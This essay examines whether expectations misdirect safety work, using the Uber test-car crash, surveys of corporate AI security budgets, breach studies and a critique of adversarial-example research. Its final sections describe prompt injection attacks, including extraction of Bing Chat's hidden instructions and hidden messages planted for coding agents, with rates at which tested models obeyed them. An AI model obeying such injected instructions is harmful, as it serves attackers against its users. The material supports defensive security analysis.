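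### Self-driving cars and crash dilemmas

In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. As carmakers and technology companies raced to build them, a philosophical puzzle became famous about whether a car whose brakes have failed should hit an old man or two children if it must hit one or the other.

Edmond Awad and colleagues put versions of this question to the public on the Moral Machine website and published the results in Nature in October 2018. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though some of these were much weaker in certain parts of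 the world. The visitors were volunteers, disproportionately young men, and the scenarios specified who would die, which no real car could predict with certainty.

Seven months before those results appeared, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

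The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking sharply at false alarms. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, or 19 metres a second, and was more than 100 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in roughly 26 metres (19² ÷ (2 × 7)). The car therefore faced no dilemma, since it only needed to recognise that something was in the way and slow down.

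The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, saying the company lacked adequate ways to assess risks, supervise its operators or deal with the boredom of watching a machine that usually works. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Arizona, which had used light regulation to try to attract testing companies, shared some of the blame for its poor oversight.

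Safety engineers were working on problems much more like this crash than like the dilemmas in the Moral Machine. The car industry already had an international standard for faults in electronics, ISO 26262, but Uber's sensors and computer had not broken down. From about 2016, engineers were drafting a second standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. It was published in 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448.

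Others were trying to work out how to show that a car was safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least that safe. A fleet with exactly the American death rate would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, so the distance is −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000). No company could drive that far before launching a product, and the count would in principle have to start again whenever a software change made the old record irrelevant.

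The danger of inattentive operators was also already known. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. Google's self-driving car project abandoned a system that expected the driver to take over, after cameras recorded test drivers doing other things and one of them asleep. As with the stuck valve, the organisation that needed these warnings did not act on them.

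The crash dilemmas took up journalists' and philosophers' time, and a German government commission issued guidelines on them in 2017, but nothing in the investigation suggests that they diverted Uber's engineers from detecting pedestrians. A reasonable defence of the Moral Machine is that even ordinary driving spreads risk among people, and the public has an interest in how that is done. For example, a car that leaves more room for a cyclist may have to drive closer to a lorry.

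Commercial hype is a more plausible cause. The New York Times reported shortly after the crash that Uber's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions, while staff prepared a demonstration ride for the new chief executive. A company that expects a rival to reach the market first has a reason to test on public roads early and to treat false alarms as a nuisance. But the safety board did not try to measure this pressure, and other companies that faced it kept two people in their cars.

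### What hindsight does to the evidence

In both the reactor accident and the Uber accident, a technical fault occurred and the person the designers had counted on to correct it did not. The knowledge needed to prevent both accidents was already available. Experts had reduced the famous danger in each field to a clear question, such as how hot the fuel would get or whom the car should spare, but nobody had an equally clear way to ask whether a tired operator would understand a panel of alarms.

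The expectations that did harm in these fields were mostly hopes. The promise of cheap electricity overloaded reactor regulators, and the promise of the breeder reactor drew money away from their research. Fear of the best-known dangers took little from other work and sometimes raised money for safety. This matters for AI because the claim that inflated expectations redirect safety effort usually blames frightening headlines.

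But people remember these three cases because the neglected danger turned out to matter, and such cases would exist even if attention were divided perfectly. Suppose the insurance company faces 20 kinds of failure, each equally likely to cause the next disaster, and has the staff to study three. If studying them makes no difference, the next disaster will come from a neglected kind 17 times out of 20. Now suppose the directors pick three kinds that are each twice as likely as the others to cause a disaster, and studying them halves that risk. The two effects cancel out, so 17 out of 20 disasters will still come from neglected kinds. Someone who looked only at the disasters would conclude that the directors had been distracted, even though they had chosen well.

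Successful precautions are also easy to overlook in hindsight. No American power reactor has suffered the large pipe break that regulators prepared for, which may mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked. Histories of misplaced attention also tend to omit the hole in the ozone layer, a dramatic and easily pictured danger that scientists reported in 1985. Within two years, governments had agreed to limit the chemicals that caused it. Even the surge in biodefence spending after the anthrax letters of 2001 cannot be judged only by whether more attacks followed.

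A fair test would list the possible failures before anyone knew which would happen, record how much money and attention each received, and compare that with the best estimates of risk at the time. The Reactor Safety Study comes close to this, because it ranked small breaks above large ones as a risk years before Three Mile Island. The reactor case is therefore the strongest evidence of misdirected effort among the three, although an engineering habit explains the misdirection better than hype does. Nanotechnology had no comparable ranking, and self-driving cars had only a set of engineering concerns that nobody had weighed against one another.

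## What companies spend on AI security

Corporate security budgets allow a fairer test of the claim than reactors or self-driving cars do. Surveys record what companies plan to buy, and separate studies record how attackers broke in, so readers can compare the two. The comparison is rough, partly because "AI security" in a budget can mean three different things.

### Three kinds of spending

A 2026 slide deck from the consultancy BCG, *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster*, distinguishes three terms. "Security for AI" means protecting a company's own AI systems. "AI for security" means using AI to defend any computer system. "AI-enabled threats" are attacks in which criminals use AI.

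At the insurance company, a filter that stops customers from hiding instructions in claim forms is security for AI. A program that sorts thousands of security alerts is AI for security, and the company might buy it just because it costs less than hiring people. A rule requiring cashiers to call back before making an urgent transfer defends against an AI-enabled threat, even though it involves no AI.

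News reports often treat these as the same thing. In September 2026 the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search published a survey in which 69% of about 500 American security chiefs named AI as a focus for new spending. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, calls this "AI for security" and describes it as the chiefs' main priority. But Hinton (2026), in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, points out that respondents could choose several priorities.

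*AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 69% of security chiefs chose AI as a priority, 51% chose automating security operations, and 39% chose better control over who can access what. These figures add up to 159%, so some respondents chose more than one priority. The 69% figure doesn't show how many put AI first or how many are buying protection for their AI systems.

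### Gartner's forecast

Gartner (2026) published a forecast in August that covers only security for AI. Gibson (2026), in *Securing AI the next big growth market*, gives the amounts for each segment, from which the shares follow:

| Segment | 2026 | Share | 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | 17.9% | $851 million | 17.8% |
| AI usage control | $433 million | 15.3% | $749 million | 15.7% |
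| AI governance platforms | $275 million | 9.7% | $462 million | 9.7% |
| AI gateways | $251 million | 8.9% | $429 million | 9.0% |
| Other | $1,368 million | 48.3% | $2,292 million | 47.9% |
| Total | $2,835 million | 100% | $4,783 million | 100% |

Application security protects programs built on AI models, and usage control limits what employees do with AI tools. Governance platforms track a company's AI systems and the rules for them. Gateways check the traffic between a company's programs and the models they use.

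Gartner expects the total to grow by 69% in 2027, but no segment's share changes by more than 0.4 percentage points. The forecast therefore shows almost no redirection between segments, but this is weak evidence because the steady shares may come from Gartner's method. Its 2026 growth rates imply a 2025 total of about $1,549 million, divided 18.0%, 15.0%, 10.0%, 9.0% and 48.0%. Real spending is unlikely to split into such round percentages, so the analysts may have estimated a total and applied the percentages to it. If so, the table would show little redirection even if some had occurred.

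The segments are also too broad to separate spending on visible threats from spending on hidden ones. Application security could include both a filter for well-known attacks and a search for unreported flaws. Gartner names no products in the "other" category, which accounts for nearly half the spending.

These forecasts come from a firm that sells advice to the companies in this market. Gartner's announcement promotes a report for its clients called *Forecasting the $16.4 Billion Opportunity in Securing AI*. Gartner also expects a wave of start-ups in application security and usage control, and expects larger security companies to then buy them. A founder who hopes for a takeover has a reason to quote such a forecast to investors, so the forecast may help bring about some of the growth it predicts.

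### New priorities in flat budgets

In the IANS survey, 45% of companies kept their security budgets flat and another 10% cut them. Average growth was 5%, up from 4% the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (2025) reports 8% growth for 2024, so growth had slowed well before the alarm about AI hacking in 2026.

Crowding out is most likely when a company adds a new priority to a flat budget, because every dollar for it has to come from something else. The more the company spends on AI, the more it could take from other work. Hinton reports that IANS gave AI its own budget line for the first time in 2026, and that AI averaged 3% of spending.

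If a company spent $10 million on security in both years and put 3% of it into AI in the second, it would have $300,000 less for other security work, assuming all the AI spending was new. A company whose budget grew by 5%, to $10.5 million, could spend 3% on AI and still have $185,000 more for everything else, before adjusting for inflation. At these averages, AI spending would displace a small amount of other security work in companies with flat budgets.

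The 3% probably understates the total, because only 24% of organisations track AI separately in their security budgets. Another 38% combine it with other security spending. The remaining 38% pay for it from the budgets of other departments, such as IT, data or innovation, where a survey of security chiefs would miss any cuts. If the insurance company's data team employs the people who check for underpayments, charging AI security to that team could lead to the loss of a checker without any cut appearing in the security budget.

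In the same survey, software, including AI, rose from 29% of the average budget to 35%, while staff fell from 39% to 37%. With 5% growth in the total budget, that would mean spending 27% more on software, about the same on staff and 8% less on everything else. Some of the change may be relabelling, since AI had no line of its own before.

Relabelling can also help neglected tasks get funded. Nick Kakolowski, who directs research at IANS, described companies "using business interest in AI as a lever" to win money for security projects. A security chief who has asked without success for better access controls may get them by presenting them as preparation for AI. Excitement about AI has then brought extra money to ordinary work, and the AI spending figure exaggerates how much the team's work has changed.

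Some security chiefs have apparently received no extra money to secure AI. Chris Schueler, who runs the security company Cyderes, said he had spent three months asking every security chief he met what budget they had received for it, and "not one" had received any new money (Alspach, 2026, *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*). This is consistent with the IANS survey, because a security chief can name AI as the priority for new money and then get none. Schueler's company sells security services, so he benefits if customers think they are underspending. Gary Brickhouse, the security chief at another security company, expects increases in 2027, once executives know how they will use AI. Until then, he said, many teams are trying only to prevent the worst outcomes.

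Large companies may be different. In *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* (The Information, September 2026), Holmes reported that the threat of AI hacking was raising budgets and changing how companies spend them. Buyers at big companies had significantly raised planned spending on systems that monitor how employees use AI and on AI models that detect vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit. Vulnerabilities were a problem long before AI, so in this case alarm about AI is directing money toward an old threat.

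### Did other security work shrink?

To show that AI spending crowds out other work, IANS would have to ask each company what it had cut or postponed to pay for AI, how much that work had cost, and whether the work would otherwise have continued. It would also need to follow the same companies for several years, since a change in the mix of companies can change the averages.

The retail and hospitality association RH-ISAC surveyed 201 security chiefs, starting in December 2025, for its *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026), produced with IANS. Nearly 90% expected to spend more on AI-related security over the next 12 to 18 months. When asked how this work was affecting the overall security budget, 42% reported no meaningful effect, 26% a moderate increase, and 28% a reallocation of existing funds within the same total. At most 3% said it was reducing other security investments.

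The last two answers are hard to reconcile, because moving money within a fixed total must reduce spending on something. Respondents may have been thinking of savings that did no harm, such as dropping a tool they no longer needed. One retail security chief saved money by passing some costs to other parts of the business, which continued the work. AI spending could therefore have reduced the money for other security work at anywhere from about 3% to 31% of companies, and the survey cannot show whether the lost work mattered.

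Another part of the same survey at first appears to show AI severely crowding out other security work. The share of security chiefs who listed vulnerability management among their key projects fell from 49% to 37%, and the share who listed business continuity planning fell from 50% to 25%. The main exception to the declines was the "other" category, where most of the written answers were about AI.

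But respondents gave fewer answers than the year before. The percentages for the latest survey add up to about 304%, or about three answers per respondent, in line with its limit of three. Those for the previous year add up to about 506%, or about five per respondent. Almost every percentage would therefore have fallen even if priorities had stayed the same. As a share of all answers, vulnerability management rose from about 10% to 12%.

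A question about the biggest sources of friction has a different flaw. People could name only three problems, so a popular new option was bound to push others down. AI was a new option that year and 62% chose it, while ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment, fell from 69% to 34%. A security chief at a large travel company said AI had not overtaken ransomware and had "just added another area of exposure to an already full plate".

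BCG's survey of 302 security chiefs in March 2026 gives stronger evidence against crowding out. It covered spending plans for more than twenty types of security product. Of the types named, firewalls had the largest share of respondents planning to cut spending, at 10%. For vulnerability management, 46% planned to spend more and 4% planned to spend less.

However, BCG reports that these companies' security spending grew by 12% in 2025, three times the IANS figure for that year. BCG surveyed companies around the world and IANS surveyed American ones, which may explain some of the gap. Most of BCG's respondents could afford to add AI without cutting anything, so their answers are weak evidence about companies with flat budgets. Even among them, 18% expected AI mainly to move spending between categories over the next three to five years.

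### What causes breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is the largest recent study of how attackers get in, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers most often got in through a software vulnerability. Stolen passwords or other credentials contributed to many more breaches than the ones where they gave attackers their first access.

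IBM's annual study is smaller, with 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, but it covers AI in more detail. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that AI-enabled malicious breaches cost an average of $6 million, about $1 million more than the average for all breaches. IBM also found that 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls (Joos, 2026).

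| Finding | Share | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with a software vulnerability | 31% | Verizon |
| Breaches that began with phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% | Verizon |
| Breaches that began with stolen credentials | 13% | Verizon |
| Breaches with stolen credentials at any stage | 39% | Verizon |
| Malicious breaches in which attackers used AI | About 25% | IBM |
| Breached organisations reporting an attack on AI models or applications | Over 20% | IBM |
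| Organisations with an AI-related incident that lacked adequate access controls | 92% | IBM |

These categories overlap. A criminal might use AI to write a phishing message, use the message to steal a password, and log in because the company required only a password. IBM would count the breach as AI-enabled, Verizon would count it as phishing and stolen credentials, and a second login step might have stopped it.

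The most common causes of attacks on AI systems themselves are also weaknesses that companies have known how to prevent for years. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) reports that the top two were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Of the companies that had an AI incident, 92% lacked adequate access controls, but this figure is harder to interpret because most companies without an incident may lack them too.

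Verizon also examined how criminals use AI, using data from Anthropic on 793 people or groups the company had caught misusing its models. Most wanted help with familiar methods. For the median technique, 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools could already do the same thing, and less than 2.5% of the techniques were rare. Phishing was the most common way of gaining entry they asked about, but the share of breaches that began with phishing had barely changed in several years. AI may have helped more criminals write fluent English without making company employees easier to fool, although Verizon's data would not capture fraud against individuals.

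Even so, the danger is real, and companies spend modestly on it. The AI line makes up about 3% of security budgets, while attackers used AI in about a quarter of the malicious breaches IBM studied. Deepfake impersonation accounted for 45% of those AI-enabled attacks, or roughly 11% of all malicious breaches (0.45 × 0.25 ≈ 0.11). The insurance company's directors were right that criminals use cloned voices, but the breach studies give reason to doubt that a product with "AI" in its name is the best defence.

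Some news reports overstated AI's role in breaches. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) ran the headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches", but the 31% is the share of all breaches that began with a vulnerability, whether or not anyone used AI. Verizon encouraged the confusion by putting the figure under a heading about "an AI world" in its own press release. Its researchers thought the increase in these breaches had more to do with slow patching than with AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

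### Is AI taking effort away from patching?

Companies have fallen behind on patching, the routine work of installing fixes for vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Verizon found that organisations fully patched only 26% of those on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch them rose from 32 days to 43.

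Growth in the amount of work may explain what looks like crowding out. The median organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11. Multiplying by the proportion fully patched gives about four in each year (11 × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 and 16 × 0.26 ≈ 4.2). This check is rough because it combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that security teams were patching as many vulnerabilities as before while the number to patch grew. Verizon likewise attributes most of the decline in the proportion patched to volume. The figures also end in 2025, before most of the AI spending in these surveys.

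AI could help with the backlog, but companies mainly use it for other tasks. Fierce Network's *IBM* (2026) reports that more than half of the organisations in IBM's study used AI agents to detect and contain threats, while only 18% used them to manage vulnerabilities. The AI models that Holmes describes could narrow this gap by finding vulnerabilities sooner. But a company that leaves most of its known vulnerabilities at least partly open gains little from finding more unless it also hires people or buys tools to fix them.

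### Spending before the losses arrive

A security chief could reply that budgets should be based on the attacks expected next year. Someone who used Verizon's report to plan for January 2027 would be relying on breaches that were 14 to 26 months old. Since those breaches, AI developers have released much more capable models. According to BCG, one of these models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, including some that human reviewers had missed for years. Verizon's researchers warned that their assessment of how criminals use AI might be out of date by publication.

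Companies seem to accept this argument. In May 2026 the Ponemon Institute, which carries out the research for IBM, contacted the organisations in the breach study again. Of the 456 that replied, 356 had heard about highly advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. IBM reports that 85% planned to raise security spending after learning what such models could do, compared with 64% that had planned to after their own breach.

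This is the most direct evidence in these surveys for premise 2, that changes in expectations change spending. News about what AI might do apparently affected plans more than an actual loss did. But the organisations had all suffered a breach before they heard the news, so the 85% may reflect both. Organisations that follow AI news may also be keener to spend, and the spending they plan may not be budgeted. IBM has an interest in the result because it sells security services, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes IBM's annual study as the one security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget".

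In the IANS survey, however, 48% of security chiefs whose budgets were growing gave increased business or operational risk as a reason, and only 3% gave a major breach in their industry. A vivid attack on a competitor therefore seems to lead few companies to spend more on security, though "increased risk" could reflect what directors had read about AI.

Even if the news about Mythos did affect companies' spending, that would not be an effect of hype. When companies made their plans, they had good evidence that the models could find and exploit vulnerabilities, so it was reasonable to expect more attacks.

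A company that expects more attacks still has to decide what to buy. Suppose criminals used to need 60 days to turn a newly announced vulnerability into a working attack. A company that took 43 days to patch it would have been safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to one day, the same company is exposed for 42 days, and it needs faster patching more than it needs another way to detect AI. Faster patching will be hard to buy, since Verizon found that 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities in the agency's catalogue were still unpatched a week after detection, regardless of the year or the company's experience.

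Companies have more reason to buy protection designed for AI systems when they give those systems more power. An AI agent that can both read customers' messages and make payments gives attackers an opening that older security tools were not built to monitor. The share of breached organisations reporting an attack on an AI model or application has also risen, from 13% in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) to more than 20% a year later. Yet BCG found that only 23% of companies monitored or logged what their agents did, and fewer than 20% had tools to detect prompt injection.

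BCG also found that companies with more of these AI-specific protections were much less likely to report serious harm from AI threats. The comparison covered only 18 companies with at least seven protections and 26 with three or fewer, and companies that buy many AI protections probably also take more care with passwords and patches. Gartner predicts that through 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls or prompt injection. Weak access controls have known remedies, but prompt injection may never be fully fixed, so a company that budgets for both as AI security still has to decide how much to spend on each.

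## Whether AI security research studied the attacks that happen

Comparing the topics of research papers with what attackers did is another way to test premise 3. Since 2013, much of AI security research has focused on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies. If real attackers rarely use them, the field may have concentrated on the threat that was easiest to demonstrate.

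### From a curiosity to a research field

By 2004, researchers were studying how spammers could fool filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that minor changes to an image could greatly change a neural network's answer. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) traces the academic study of adversarial examples in neural networks to that paper.

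*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on machine learning security in the previous six years. Yet almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models.

The problem suited publication because it was easy to state and to score. In a common version, the attacker may change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. If x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and brightness is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rule for every pixel i is

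|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255

Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images a model still classifies correctly when an attacker alters them within a set limit. Researchers could all use the same public images, and competitions gave points to attackers for lowering robust accuracy and to defenders for keeping it high. The results also made striking pairs of photographs that looked identical, with one labeled correctly and the other absurdly.

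Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) report a typical set of scores in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*. They trained a model to recognise small photographs, first in the ordinary way and then with adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data.

| Test images | Accuracy after ordinary training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.1% | 82.6% |
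| Altered by an attacker who can see inside the model | 2.3% | 51.6% |
| Altered by an attacker who sees only its answers | 42.7% | 81.3% |

Adversarial training helped a great deal against both attackers, but the model still failed on almost half of the images from the stronger one. It also made two and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary photographs as it had before the training.

### Why defences stalled

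Many other defences did worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined the nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and circumvented seven of them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame the lack of progress largely on a narrow focus on raising benchmark scores without rigorous evaluation. Critics often broke a defence with standard attacks that already existed when its paper came out. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) found that methods for evaluating attacks had still not kept pace with the attacks.

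Eykholt and colleagues put more of the blame on what reviewers accept. Their example is a 2023 paper about fooling a hospital system that detects improper access to patient records. In the paper's scenario, a doctor or nurse has full access to the detection model and knows at least part of the hospital's access log. Thirty percent of the log is about 24,700 requests a week, but a doctor who saw 20 patients every day would observe only 140. An attacker with the help of technical staff could probably bypass the detector altogether.

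Reviewers were much stricter with defences than with attacks, and expected them to be almost perfect, even against attacks nobody had yet devised. In 2023 two major security conferences accepted 21 papers on evasion attacks, the type that includes adversarial examples, and four on defences against them. These numbers do not prove bias, because good defences may be harder to devise and the count leaves out rejected papers.

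Researchers also rarely studied how to protect the system around the model. All 31 evasion defences in an IBM software library try either to filter out altered inputs or to make the model handle them better. Eykholt and colleagues instead tested monitors that detect when a user submits a series of nearly identical images, as attackers tend to do. One monitor caught 93 of 100 attacks on the adversarially trained model by the stronger attacker and 87 of 100 by the weaker one. It raised no false alarms on more than 132,000 ordinary images and recordings. An attacker who knew about the monitor could still evade it, but doing so took more time and effort.

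### What attackers did instead

Many published attacks use gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect a model's output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against gradient-based attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that specialists had known for decades, such as misspelled words and blurred images.

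This sample would miss the most successful attacks, because those attacks would make the detector confident that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. But the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last, so a criminal who wants to start stealing soon might prefer the third team's approach.

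Academic papers on attacks against machine learning rarely consider the money and time an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 such papers that the top four security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, reached a similar view after testing them. The vulnerabilities often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. They concluded that the adversarial examples that researchers studied most often were not a significant concern for real deployments.

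Criminals have fooled models for profit. In a 2018 case that Eykholt and colleagues describe, two fraudsters used photographs and a deepfake app to get past a Chinese facial recognition system and issue fake tax invoices. They needed convincing faces, not imperceptible changes to an image. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding by Apruzzese and co-authors that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system.

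### How much access attackers have

An attack can be realistic even if nobody has reported it, as long as attackers could get the access it requires. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, investigated this with an anonymous survey of 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data. The survey ran from April to July 2023. It asked whether outsiders could reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or inspect the model itself. Grosse and colleagues then compared the answers with the access that academic papers assume for six types of attack:

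| Attack | Attacker's aim | Respondents whose systems gave outsiders the access required |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Make a model worse by altering its training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Make a model respond wrongly to a chosen trigger | 4.7% |
| Evasion, seeing inside the model | Get a wrong answer by altering an input | 4.1% |
| Evasion, without seeing inside | Get a wrong answer by altering an input | 34.6% |
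| Model stealing | Copy a model without permission | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Learn whether a certain record was in the training data | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Learn general facts about the training data | 4.8% |

Each of the six attacks was possible against some of the systems, so Grosse and colleagues concluded that all of them were relevant in practice. The poisoning figure counts only direct access to the training data, but an attacker could also tamper with public sources that a company later uses.

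However, papers tended to assume that attackers had too much access. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, but at most 10.7% of respondents took that much of their data from public sources. Of 11 papers on evasion without seeing inside the model, eight used attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 attempts, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range.

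This second mismatch is less serious than it looks. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 attempts or set no limit, so an attack that takes 1,000 attempts is possible on their systems too. Respondents may also have been unaware of leaks that gave outsiders more access.

The survey measured opportunities for attack, so it cannot show how often attacks happen. It also provides little evidence about applications built on language models, because Grosse and colleagues excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

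Even a possible attack may not be worth defending against. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) compares the cost of successful attacks with the cost of the extra mistakes that a robust model makes. If an attack and an ordinary mistake cost the same, the robust model is worth using only when attacks make up more than z ÷ A of all inputs, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is the accuracy lost by using the robust model. For the model that Eykholt and colleagues trained, this is 0.105 ÷ 0.931, or about 11%. The calculation favors the robust model, because it assumes that the model classifies attackers' images as accurately as ordinary ones and leaves out the extra cost of training.

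Suppose instead that the insurance company uses a model with the same accuracy to check photographs of damage, and that each successful fraud costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake. By the same reasoning, the threshold falls to about 0.13% of photographs. Robust models could be worthwhile for some fraud detection even if most companies don't need them. But the company would first have to consider whether fraudsters would alter pixels when they could send a photograph of someone else's damaged car.

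### The case for working ahead of attackers

Researchers who wait for the first victims may start too late, since defences can take years to develop. Even *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which criticises much of the field's work, accepts that researchers should consider hypothetical threats. It asks only that they favour realistic situations and give at least one plausible example of the attack. This standard is reasonable, but the hospital scenario shows how easily a paper can seem to meet it. Early research is also most useful if it produces protection by the time attackers arrive, but after a decade the field had little protection to offer beyond adversarial training.

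Simplified problems can still teach general lessons. Fixed limits on pixel changes let researchers show that they were overestimating their defences, and that a fair test needs an attacker who knows how the defence works. Schwinn and colleagues want research on language models to use simpler problems too, for example by testing one type of harm at a time. They criticise the pursuit of benchmark scores but also want more measurable goals, because progress on a problem that nobody can score is even easier to overstate.

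The field's broadest warning was that people who control a model's input may be able to control its output, and prompt injection has proved it right. In 2023 people used prompt injection to extract the confidential instructions behind Microsoft's Bing Chat, as *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Eykholt and colleagues describe prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to bypass its safeguards) as the new form of adversarial evasion.

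However, the field's standard problem, small changes to an image's pixels, was a poor guide to the details of prompt injection. Attackers can write a prompt injection in ordinary language without calculating gradients, and a defence against small pixel changes doesn't help a language model tell instructions from data.

### Prompt injection in real use

By 2026 researchers were searching for prompt injections outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) drew on 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,400 cases. Many came from website owners dealing with unwanted AI visitors. About 4,000 were meant to protect data, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. In tests on 13 models, compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received a page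 as plain text. It fell to about 1% or less when the models also received the page's structure.

Attacks were rarer still on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and AI agents increasingly read messages from strangers. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million items for text hidden from people but visible to AI agents. They found 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems. Only 43 of these were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items searched. About two thirds of the hidden messages came from projects coordinating their own agents.

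One in five of the 43 attackers named the real tools or output fields of the agent they were targeting, which suggests they had read how the project used it. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. After a simple filter removed the hidden text, no model carried out any. This supports the view of Eykholt and colleagues that defenders should protect the whole system. The filter would not stop an attacker who wrote instructions in plain view, though, and the search would have missed such an attack too.

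Nakibly and Babo had first tried searching a month of GitHub activity for suspicious phrases. Initial filtering left 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. At least 41 of the false alarms came from people reporting, discussing or testing for such attacks, compared with the seven candidates that remained.

Google also scanned the public web for indirect prompt injections and found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote businesses. Malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were. Attackers were not yet using techniques from published research at scale. Google expects more and better attacks as AI agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. Help Net Security reports in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* that the security company Forcepoint found similar wording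 on several websites and took this as a sign of organised tools.

Real attackers have also targeted the ordinary software around AI models. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI systems that the company set up to observe attackers. The attackers looked for exposed servers, tried to run their own programs at the owners' expense, and exploited known software flaws, sometimes within a day of the flaws being published. Zenity sells AI security, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks, but its findings match evidence from company breaches that attackers often exploit familiar weaknesses.

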